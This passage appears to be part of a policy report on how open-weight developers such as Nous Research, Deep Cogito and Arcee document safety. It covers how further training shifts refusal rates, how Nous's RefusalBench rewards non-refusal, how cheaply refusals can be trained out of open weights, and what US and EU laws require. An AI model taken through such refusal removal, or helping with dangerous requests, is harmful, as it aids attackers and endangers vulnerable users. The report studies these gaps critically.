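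Models trained from the same base model had unsafe rates from 3.0% to 55.7% on SORRY-Bench. A company's choice of base model is therefore a very poor guide to how often its finished model refuses. On AILuminate, the ordinary assistant gave about twice as many unsafe answers at the end of training as it had after the first stage. A company that tested only after the first stage would have published about half the finished model's unsafe rate.

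The version with the highest rate of unsafe answers was trained with reinforcement learning on general tasks, without first being trained on examples. Part of the increase may be due to competence, because the judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave substantial help, and a base model often rambles or misses the point. Training that makes a model better at answering questions will also make it better at answering harmful ones, unless the developer teaches it to refuse them. This is a particular concern for a company that takes a base model and trains it mainly to reason.

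Latif and colleagues also compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights in both modes. Reasoning raised the unsafe rate at every size. The increase was largest in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 31.7% to 40.8%, and at 8 billion parameters it was small enough to be chance. Cogito v2.1 has a similar switch, so even a good test in one mode would leave its safety in the other uncertain.

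The ordinary and reasoning versions of OLMo were trained on different data, so the gap between them may not be due to reasoning. All the models in the experiment were also much smaller than Cogito v2.1, and larger models may differ in how much of their refusal behavior they keep. Still, the results are strong enough that the company doing the further training should be responsible for running refusal tests on the model it releases.

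If the results are poor, the company can often improve them with little training data. Latif and colleagues made a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model safer with only 30 different training prompts, while largely preserving its math score. The same Claude model guided the training and graded the outcome, so an independent judge might find a smaller improvement.

### Tracing Cogito v2.1 to its source

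A business that wants to use Cogito v2.1 and looks for safety information in DeepSeek's documents has to work out which parts still describe Cogito.

| Information | Checklist items | Would DeepSeek's results still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of the original training data | 8 | Yes, since Deep Cogito started from the model that learned from it |
| Dangerous knowledge and skills | 1 and 4 | Partly, as a rough minimum |
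| Refusals, deception, known weaknesses | 2, 3 and 9 | No, they depend on later training |
| Findings of outside testers | 5 | Only findings about the base model |
| Thresholds, reasons for release, plans | 6, 7 and 10 | No, Deep Cogito makes these decisions itself |

Deep Cogito's models inherit data filtering from their base model more than any other item, and that filtering is undisclosed. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the only information about the base model's training data is that it amounts to 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English. The dataset is private, so Deep Cogito probably couldn't describe the filtering even if it wanted to.

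DeepSeek's technical report on V3 mainly covers design, training and capability, so there was little safety testing for Deep Cogito to inherit. Other companies' tests can fill some of the gap, if the reader checks which model was tested. For example, Meta found a low refusal rate for DeepSeek V3, but it tested DeepSeek's finished assistant. Deep Cogito started from the base model, so Cogito could refuse far more often, or even less.

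DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning models from the same base as Cogito v2.1, and most of Cogito's biological knowledge would have come from that base's training. SecureBio's tests of R1-0528's biological ability therefore give a rough idea of what Cogito knows. This evidence is indirect, but it is more informative than a refusal rate from a model with different later training.

Deep Cogito can cite more safety testing for its smaller models, which are built on Llama. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 included trials of whether the model helped volunteers plan cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Nous Research can cite the same trials for Hermes 4. But Meta ran them on its own version of Llama, which both startups have since modified.

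INTELLECT-3, which the American company Prime Intellect released in November 2025, is a similar case. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and trained it further on examples and by reinforcement learning. Information about the original training data therefore has to come from Zhipu, but finding out how often INTELLECT-3 refuses requires testing INTELLECT-3 itself. Prime Intellect also managed the computing cluster for Trinity, and Arcee used Prime Intellect's software for reinforcement learning, so the two models share part of their training method. Users with questions about Trinity's original data, however, can ask Arcee, the company that released it.

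Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would make such tracing easier. Developers would list the models that theirs descends from, including any that generated its training data, and explain where its safety training came from. They would also report tests of how the model behaves. For Cogito v2.1, the list of models would take only a few lines, but the card would also need test results that nobody appears to have published.

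### Trinity and Cogito on the ten-item checklist

Arcee's marks come from the four Trinity Large cards and the technical report. For Deep Cogito, "none found" means searches in early December 2026 found no disclosure on the subject. This is weaker than "absent" because a launch post or card could still contain a relevant sentence.

| Item | Arcee: Trinity Large | Deep Cogito: Cogito v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
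| 1. CBRN and cyber results | Absent | None found |
| 2. Loss-of-control results | Absent | None found |
| 3. Refusal and jailbreak results | Absent | None found |
| 4. Tests with safeguards removed | Absent | None found |
| 5. Named outside testers | Absent | None found |
| 6. Thresholds or a safety framework | Absent | None found |
| 7. Reasons for the release decision | Absent | None found |
| 8. Filtering of training data | Absent | None found; original data private |
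| 9. Known limits and advice to users | Stated in words, for TrueBase and Base only | None found |
| 10. Plans for reports and corrections after release | Absent | None found |

Two of Arcee's marks are borderline. The TrueBase card has a section called "Rationale for Release", but it covers only the benefits to research. Arcee doesn't discuss why it thought the risk acceptable, which item 7 requires. For item 4, Arcee tested two versions of the model that had no refusal training, which most companies find hard to do, but it didn't test for dangerous capabilities.

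## What does Nous Research document when it treats refusals as a fault?

Unlike Arcee and Deep Cogito, Nous Research publishes refusal scores for its own models, the Hermes series, but it counts most refusals as failures. The company wants a model to follow its user's values. The Hermes 4 technical report therefore shows in some detail how willing the model is to answer, but includes no test of how much harm its answers could do.

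Since it released Hermes 4 in August 2025, Nous has raised another $90 million at a valuation that The Wall Street Journal put at $1.5 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*. The money will pay for a business version of Hermes Agent, a program that carries out tasks using whichever language model the user picks.

### Why Nous wants fewer refusals

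In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) argue that a language model can act in the world only through the applications people build around it. They think guardrails belong in those applications, because a guardrail inside the model rules out whole lines of thought in advance. They write, "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime." They removed refusals from the training data and trained the model to follow its instructions exactly.

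Nous Research's *Freedom at the frontier* calls Hermes 3 "unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable" and criticizes many closed models for refusing simple questions. The model card for *Hermes 4 14B* describes the model as "aligned to you" and lists lower refusal rates among the improvements over Hermes 3. Tommy Shaughnessy, a venture capitalist who has invested in Nous, wrote that an open model that refuses everything is pointless, according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT*.

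Nous Research's essay *Open Source AI Ethics* argues that tools are neutral and that anyone can already find dangerous information in search engines and books. It claims that language models will no more create bioterrorists than celebrity cookbooks have created top chefs. It also accuses parts of the industry of deliberately confusing catastrophic risks with whether a chatbot can say controversial things.

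### How Nous trained Hermes 4

*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes of model. The 405- and 70-billion-parameter versions started from Meta's Llama 3.1, and the 14-billion version from Alibaba's Qwen3. Nous trained them on about 5 million examples, of which 3.5 million include written reasoning. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the largest version on 56 billion tokens took about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly an eightieth of the estimate for Inkling's first stage. The two larger versions therefore got most of their knowledge from Meta's training.

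A system called DataForge produced many of the examples. It takes a passage from the web, turns it into another kind of document, writes a task based on the result and generates an answer. A second model then grades the answer, usually for coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. Harmfulness isn't on that list. Nous also kept much of the Hermes 3 data, from which it had already removed refusals. The report doesn't describe any training to decline harmful requests.

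Nous calls the result "neutrally aligned", but a sample in the report's appendix suggests that the model picked up views during training. When Hermes 4 was asked, with no system prompt, what China and the United States have done wrong as governments, its reasoning included a plan to keep "strict neutrality as per guidelines", although it had been given no guidelines. The reasoning also ruled out endorsing the word "genocide" for China's treatment of the Uyghurs. Nous used DeepSeek's R1 to write some of the training examples, so these habits may come from R1 or another teacher model. Removing refusals from the data doesn't remove the teacher model's judgements about what is sensitive.

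Hermes 4's behavior also changes a lot with small changes to its set-up. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the word "assistant" with "me" in the marker that opens the model's turn and added a suitable system prompt. The model then often wrote as a peer, with fewer disclaimers. Nous presents this as a strength, but a safety test with the standard set-up may not reflect what users will see. Nous doesn't give a refusal score for the altered set-up.

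Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* announces a later release built on Seed-OSS-36B-Base, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Together, the Hermes 4 models inherit data from three developers, and Meta's safety tests of Llama don't apply to the versions based on Qwen and Seed-OSS.

### How RefusalBench works

Nous built its own refusal test, RefusalBench. Teknium and colleagues listed 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse, then wrote 166 prompts by hand to cover them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 classifies each response as a refusal or not. A model normally scores higher for not refusing.

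Nous reverses the scoring in three categories, so that refusing earns the credit. They are harm specific to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. The published score is an average over five runs. The report doesn't print a formula, but the description implies this one:

score = 100 × (ordinary prompts answered + reversed prompts refused) / 166

If Nous spread its prompts evenly, about 16 of the 166 are in the reversed categories, where a refusal earns the point. A model that refused everything would then score about 10, and one that answered everything about 90. Hermes 4 405B scored 57.1 in reasoning mode, which is about 95 prompts. That score doesn't show how the model handled the reversed prompts, which would matter a great deal to a parent. It could have refused all 16 and answered 79 of the other 150, or helped with all 16 and answered 95 of the others.

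The lowest scores are odd. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 4.8, about half of what a model would get by refusing everything. The reversed categories may have fewer prompts than an even spread would give them, or the judge may not have counted some good answers as refusals. A model that responds to a mention of suicide with sympathy and a crisis line number hasn't refused to talk, so it might lose points on RefusalBench.

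| Model | Score | With reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 39.9 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.2 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.3 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.7 | – |
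| Cogito 405B | 15.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 | – |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.8 | – |

The scores date from August 2025, and newer models have replaced nearly all the models in the table. Nous doesn't appear to have published scores for the leading models of 2026. Nous wrote that Hermes 4.3 had the best RefusalBench result of any popular model, but the announcement doesn't give the figure.

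Nous chose categories that leading models usually refuse, so those models were bound to score badly. If we treat the 166 prompts as a sample of the requests Nous might have written, the score for Hermes 4 405B also has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, which is more than its lead over Grok 4. Running the test five times doesn't reduce this margin, because the prompts stay the same.

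Llama 3.1 405B, Cogito 405B and Hermes 4 405B all come from the same Meta base model, but they scored 21.7, 15.4 and 57.1. Nous's later training accounts for the difference, which matches what Latif and colleagues found in much smaller models. The Cogito score is a rare outside measurement of how often one of Deep Cogito's models refuses, though it predates Cogito v2.1. Every model that Nous tested both with and without reasoning scored higher with it.

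Hermes 4 405B would have refused more than a third of the ordinary prompts even if it had received no credit in the reversed categories. Its scores therefore don't support VentureBeat's description of Hermes 4 as designed to answer nearly any request.

Two unrelated benchmarks now share the name RefusalBench, so anyone looking for newer results should check which one they have found. One measures refusals of biology questions. The other, *RefusalBench* (2026), tests whether a model declines to answer when the documents it is working from don't support an answer.

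### What a high score means

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, and the model's score of 5.6 suggests that the training worked, but Nous would call this result censorship. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models will write persuasive material on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. It counts near-zero compliance by GPT and Claude models as progress, and criticises Gemini 3 Pro for complying with almost every request.

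The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the refusals are good, because that depends on the request. Nous's essay distinguishes catastrophic risks from controversial speech, but RefusalBench combines 29 categories into one score and rewards answers in all of them. Given how Nous chose the categories, some probably cover weapons or hacking. If so, a model gains as much by helping with an attack as by telling a rude joke. Separate scores for each category would let readers with different values draw their own conclusions, which Nous says it wants for users.

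RefusalBench also doesn't measure whether an answer is any good. The judge only checks for refusals, so a confident but useless recipe for a nerve agent counts as a success. The 14B Hermes model has the highest score in the table, so using RefusalBench to rank the models by danger would put the least knowledgeable one first. The 14B model got only 5.5% on a test of short factual questions, against 25.8% for the 405B version, and 60.2% on a set of difficult science questions, against 70.6%.

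Nous deserves credit for releasing the responses from its Hermes 4 evaluations along with the models. It did the same for Hermes 4.3 and included the scoring. Outsiders can therefore read the responses in the reversed categories and work out what the total doesn't show. They can't check the safety scores on the Inkling card this way. Nous claimed at the Hermes 4 launch to have set a new standard for transparency in benchmarking, and that claim is reasonable for refusals.

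### Are refusals worth having in an open model?

The best argument for Nous's position is that further training can remove refusals from open weights, which Thinking Machines also accepts. Nous trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Hermes 3, on data without refusals, in 147 hours of processor time. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $440, and it covered training a complete assistant, not just removing refusals. If a determined attacker can do this, refusals mostly get in the way of people with no bad intentions.

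The biology benchmark *RefusalBench* found nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 would refuse most of a biologist's ordinary questions. This result is specific to biology, since Kimi K2.6 did very well on the harmless prompts in FORTRESS.

But this evidence also counts against Nous. Grok 4.20 reliably refused the dangerous requests and almost never refused the harmless ones, so a developer doesn't have to choose between a model that refuses too much and one that helps with everything. The biology benchmark ranks models by the share of dangerous prompts they refuse minus the share of harmless prompts they refuse, so models that refuse everything or nothing score zero. Nous could raise Hermes's score by making it refuse more of the dangerous prompts without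 refusing more of the harmless ones.

Nous is right that users have different values. A novelist, a police trainer and a nurse may all need answers that a cautious assistant would withhold, and a company in San Francisco is badly placed to settle political questions for everyone. But Nous has also made some decisions for its users. By reversing the score for three categories, it accepts that a model should sometimes refuse regardless of what the user wants. Its disagreement with the large laboratories is therefore about which requests a model should refuse, and it hasn't explained why these include trafficking but apparently not weapons.

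Attackers' ability to remove refusals matters less when the person asking isn't a skilled attacker, because retraining a model is easy for an engineer and hard for most other people. A model that arrives with few refusals saves them the trouble. How much difference this makes is uncertain, because other people already post altered copies of popular models, and someone who can install Hermes can install one of those. Nous also runs a chat site that requires no installation. The company controls the servers there, so the argument that attackers can remove refusals from open weights doesn't apply. VentureBeat's *Nous Research just launched an API* notes that the company's models include some guardrails despite the "unrestricted" marketing.

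Vulnerable users are a harder case for Nous. Someone in a crisis who asks about suicide methods isn't trying to defeat a safeguard and won't retrain the model if it declines, so a refusal still works even though any engineer could remove it, especially if the model also offers some help. Nous seems to agree, since suicide is one of its three exceptions. It also included a simulated distressed user in its informal tests of Hermes 4, but the report's discussion of those tests covers role-play and politics and gives no finding on that user.

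When users left the system prompt blank and asked "Who are you?", the largest Hermes 3 model sometimes played a frightened person with amnesia and begged for help. Nous was open about this, publishing the exchange and inviting people to explore it. But the example is concerning because a lonely user who came across such a reply could find it distressing.

Nous proposes moving guardrails into the application. This can work for a bank's chatbot, but it does little when someone runs Hermes on a home computer, because that person is both the developer and the user. The 14B version is small enough to run at home, and it had the highest RefusalBench score.

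### The missing capability tests

A company that trains its model to refuse can argue that a release is safe because the model isn't capable of serious harm or because it usually declines to help. Nous has given up most of the second argument, so it has more reason than other companies to test the first. The cookbook comparison also depends on the first argument, because a language model may be able to work out why a particular laboratory procedure failed, which a cookbook can't do for a failed sauce. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on this kind of troubleshooting and found it worse than experts. If Hermes also did badly, Nous would have some evidence for its claim about bioterrorists.

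Teknium and colleagues tested Hermes 4 on mathematics, programming, general knowledge, reading and creative writing, but they report no tests of biological, chemical or cyber capabilities. Like Arcee, Nous could have added a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge with little extra work. It would also have had fewer refusals to suppress before running it than most companies do.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Hermes 4 added little risk when it came out. Nous compared it with DeepSeek's R1-0528, the version SecureBio used as its reference when testing gpt-oss on biology. R1 scored higher than Hermes 4 405B on difficult science questions (78.1% against 70.6%) and on programming (71.8% against 61.4%). Anyone who wanted a more capable model could have downloaded R1 and removed its refusals. Nous didn't make this argument, which is a decent one, though general science scores are only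 a rough guide to dangerous skills.

Meta's tests of Llama 3 are less useful because Meta ran them before Nous trained the model to reason at length. Hermes 4 405B solved 81.9% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition with reasoning on and 11.4% with it off.

Outside assessments of Hermes have mostly covered subjects other than safety. Sam Paech independently verified the 405B model's results on three tests he created for emotional intelligence and creative writing. The European OSAI Index covers DeepHermes, another Nous model, but doesn't rate safety. Nous doesn't mention an outside check of its refusal scores or name an outside safety tester.

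By Nous Research's own reasoning, a reader should look for guardrails in applications, and the company now makes one of the most popular, Hermes Agent. Dina reports from the company's figures that people have cloned it more than 24 million times. The company's index of its main pages lists instructions for installing, configuring and operating the agent, but no safety framework, system card or usage policy. The instructions may well cover security, but they are not a test of what the agent does when a user asks for something harmful.

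### Hermes 4 on the ten-item checklist

These marks come from the technical report, the 14B model's card and the company's launch posts and essays.

| Item | Mark | What Nous published |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN and cyber results | None found | Only general science and programming scores |
| 2. Loss-of-control results | None found | – |
| 3. Refusal and jailbreak results | Numbers given | RefusalBench scores for three sizes, with the responses |
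| 4. Tests with safeguards removed | None found | – |
| 5. Named outside testers | None found | An outside check of writing scores only |
| 6. Thresholds or a safety framework | None found | – |
| 7. Reasons for the release decision | Stated in words | A general essay on why open models add little danger |
| 8. Filtering of training data | None found | Filters for quality and format |
| 9. Known limits and advice to users | Stated in words | Behaviour changes with the system prompt and role label |
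| 10. Plans for reports and corrections after release | None found | – |

The marks for items 7 and 9 are generous, because the essay is about open AI in general and could be used to justify releasing almost any model, and because Nous describes the sensitivity to prompts as an attraction rather than a limit. Item 4 could have been the easiest for Nous to satisfy, since Hermes 4 already refuses less than most models. A few dangerous-capability scores for the 405B version would have filled both that row and the first.

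## What does the law require these companies to publish?

As of early December 2026, no American law appears to require any of the five companies to publish the result of a safety test. California's and New York's laws on the most powerful models apply only above an amount of training computation that none of the five has reached. A separate California law covers all five, but it concerns training data. The European Union sets a lower threshold, and Inkling is probably just above it, but most of the documents the EU requires go to regulators and business customers.

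### How much computation the models took

These laws classify models by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, and the EU sets one at 10²⁵. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per training token gives an estimate for each base model, including the two that Deep Cogito and Nous took from other developers.

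| Base model | Company using it | Active parameters × training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of EU line | Share of California line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 41 billion × 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 111% | 11% |
| Beam | Reflection | 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| Trinity Large | Arcee | 13 billion × 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 13% | 1% |
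| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Deep Cogito | 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Nous | 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 379% | 38% |

The estimates are rough, and Inkling's is only 11% above the EU line. But they cover only the first stage of training and leave out some of the computation used to relate the tokens in a long text to one another. Including either would raise the total, so Inkling is more likely to be above the EU line than below it. For the total to reach California's line, Inkling's later training would have to use about eight times as much computation as the first stage.

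It is harder to tell whether Beam reaches the EU line. Reflection would have needed about 71 trillion tokens to reach it by pre-training alone, three times as many as it used. But Beam's reinforcement learning took more than twice as much processor time as its pre-training. If the processors did as many operations per hour in both stages, the total would be at least three times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used in pre-training, or about 10²⁵, which is the EU line. The true figure is probably lower, because a model spends much of its reinforcement learning generating text, which processors do less efficiently. If reinforcement learning was half as efficient as pre-training, the total would be about 6.7 × 10²⁴.

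Trinity is well below both thresholds. The EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, and Trinity's data included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model with 10 billion parameters generated all of them, that would add 1.6 × 10²³ operations, or about an eighth of Trinity's total.

### California's SB 53

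California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its text, archived online by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Any developer above that line must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report has to include the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of these items concerns safety testing. A model card can serve as the report, and Inkling's card already includes most of these items.

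The law requires much more of a developer whose gross revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That company must publish and follow a safety framework that covers its capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. With each new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. These duties match several items on the ten-item checklist, though a summary could easily leave out the scores. The company can redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety if it explains the redaction as far as it safely can.

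The billions that Thinking Machines and Reflection have raised from investors aren't revenue, so they don't count towards the $500 million limit. A takeover could put either company over the limit, because affiliates' revenue also counts. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. If Nvidia bought Reflection, as the Financial Times reported it might, Nvidia's revenue would put Reflection far above the limit. Reflection would still have to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations before any of these duties applied.

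SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. In AGORA's copy of the law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes posting the weights for download.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also bears on the startups' main safety argument. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Developers can disregard information publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model".

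Nous's argument that dangerous information is already in books and search engines would fit that exclusion. Thinking Machines and Reflection mainly compare their models with other open-weight models, a comparison the exclusion doesn't cover. They might still argue that their models wouldn't contribute "materially" to a disaster because attackers could use another model. But if a future Inkling crossed the law's threshold, the company couldn't dismiss a dangerous answer just because a Chinese model gives the same one.

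The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers above the revenue limit. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish the basic report, disclose critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

The legislature left this gap deliberately. In its findings, it said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but warned that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, after considering the views of the open-source community.

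### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the original placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

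The final version of New York's RAISE Act covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original version applied only if a model's computing also cost more than $100 million. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties. The heavier duties fall on large developers, which must publish and follow a safety framework. The boundary between the tiers is again $500 million in annual revenue, according to AI Law Wiki. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

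None of the five companies would have any obligations under the RAISE Act for its current models. Other states may follow the same pattern. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups an Illinois bill, then awaiting the governor's signature, with the California and New York laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If those states also adopt California's threshold, their laws won't bring the startups any closer to having to publish safety results.

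### California's training-data law

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers that make a generative AI system available to Californians to post documentation about its training data on their websites, according to the legislative summary that CalMatters posts with SB 53. The requirement covers systems released since January 2022 and applies again with each new release or substantial modification. The law has no threshold for computation or revenue.

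The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets that covers twelve subjects. These include the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers don't have to publish the data or describe any tests of the model. The law sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, and a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

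One of the twelve subjects is relevant to safety. A developer must disclose any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the data and its purpose. A company that removed documents about making weapons would have to mention it, at least in general terms. Thinking Machines Lab uses very similar words on the Inkling card, writing that curation includes "cleaning, processing, and modifying datasets" and may include filtering for safety. The similarity suggests that the company wrote this sentence with AB 2013 in mind, which may explain why it gives so little detail about what the filters did.

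The law probably also explains why Inkling has a separate document on training data. In it, Thinking Machines Lab writes that its datasets include material in the public domain and material that "may be subject to intellectual property protection", drawn from the open internet, public repositories and third parties. These statements cover sources and copyright but don't name any source, and almost any developer of a large language model could make them.

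Deep Cogito may have a bigger problem, since the European Open Source AI Index found no information about the data it used in its own training. If the company has posted nothing elsewhere on its website, it probably doesn't comply.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It covers American companies that make their models available in the EU, even as free downloads. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

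Developers of general-purpose models have four basic duties:

- They must keep technical documentation, which they give to regulators on request.
- They must give information to businesses that build on the model.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- They must publish a summary of the content used for training, following the Commission's template.

The Act exempts open-source models from the first two requirements. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and how to use it, under a licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT that lets people freely use, change and share the model. Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't qualify, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that restrict some users, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. The exemption doesn't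 cover the copyright or training summary requirements, so Arcee still has to publish a summary for Trinity Large.

The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties apply regardless of the company's revenue, which is the biggest difference from California's law.

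A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and Thinking Machines has a reasonable case that Inkling doesn't have them. It says that Inkling isn't the strongest model available, and it found the model well below the frontier in its loss-of-control tests. But the Commission can reject a rebuttal, and it can also designate a model below the computation threshold. Thinking Machines doesn't mention a notification or a rebuttal on the Inkling card.

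Even if Inkling counts as a systemic-risk model, the public might not learn much more about it. The Act would require Thinking Machines to run tests and document them for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but not to publish the scores. European regulators could have the test results for the refusal-suppressed variants, for example, while researchers and customers still had only the company's description of them.

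#### Inkling's card and the EU form

The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers show that they comply, includes a model documentation form. Much of the Inkling card closely follows this form. Both have sections for general information, model properties and methods of distribution. They also share unusually specific entries, such as "legal name of the model provider", required hardware, required software, data provenance and curation methodologies. Thinking Machines is very unlikely to have arrived at this layout independently.

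The card also omits some of the form's entries, including the computation used in training, the training time, the energy consumed and the size of the dataset. These entries are meant only for regulators, so omitting them from a public card doesn't break any rule. Publishing the computation figure would still be useful, because it would replace the estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ and show whether Inkling is above the EU threshold.

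This layout helps explain why the card is short and has so much administrative detail. The form has no entry for dangerous-capability test results because the code covers those in a separate chapter on systemic risk. Thinking Machines added its benchmark table and four paragraphs on safety to a structure designed for other information.

#### The Code of Practice

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models. A company that signs that chapter agrees to write a safety framework and, before releasing each such model, to send the AI Office a report with its evaluations and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It has to publish summaries of these documents only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signing would therefore move a company toward the largest laboratories' testing practices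 much more than toward their publishing practices.

None of the five companies was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the code in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were on it, while Meta had refused to sign. Thinking Machines and Reflection hadn't released any models at that point and could have signed since. Inkling's use of the form doesn't prove a signature, because anyone can copy it without signing the code.

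### Who has to document a modified model?

The laws differ on whether someone who retrains another company's model, as Deep Cogito and Nous did, takes on the original developer's duties.

SB 53 is ambiguous about whether a startup that retrains another developer's frontier model becomes a frontier developer itself. In AGORA's copy, the computation that counts includes both the original training run and any later training "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a lightly retrained copy of a frontier model may be a frontier model too. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which suggests that only the person's own computation counts. If so, a startup could retrain a model far above the law's computing threshold without taking on a frontier developer's duties. This doesn't currently affect Deep Cogito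 or Nous, because their base models are below the threshold. The RAISE Act probably has the same ambiguity, since it adopted California's definition of covered models.

AB 2013 is clearer because it defines a developer to include someone who substantially modifies a system for public use. Retraining counts if it materially changes what the system does or how well it works. Deep Cogito and Nous therefore have to document the data they use in their own training.

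Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes. Nous used about 1.4 × 10²³ operations to train Hermes 4 405B from Meta's Llama, less than half a percent of what Meta used to train Llama itself. Nous is therefore far below the threshold, even though Llama is well above the systemic-risk line and Nous made it much less likely to refuse requests.

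Deep Cogito would cross the threshold at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations of further training. An Nvidia H100 processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 760,000 hours, which would cost roughly $2.3 million at $3 an hour. With $13 million in seed money, Deep Cogito could have afforded this, though further training of this kind often takes much less computation.

For Inkling, the guidelines' threshold for taking on a provider's duties would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations of retraining, more than Reflection used to pre-train Beam. Hardly any customer will do that much. Removing the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so someone who publishes a copy of Inkling without refusals would take on none of those duties.

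### Federal testing of new models

The federal government has concentrated on testing models before release. President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

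Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing or approval. It doesn't require anyone to publish results, and it doesn't mention open-weight models. Reflection released Beam's weights eleven days after announcing the model, so it might have had to wait longer if it had taken part and given the government the full 30 days.

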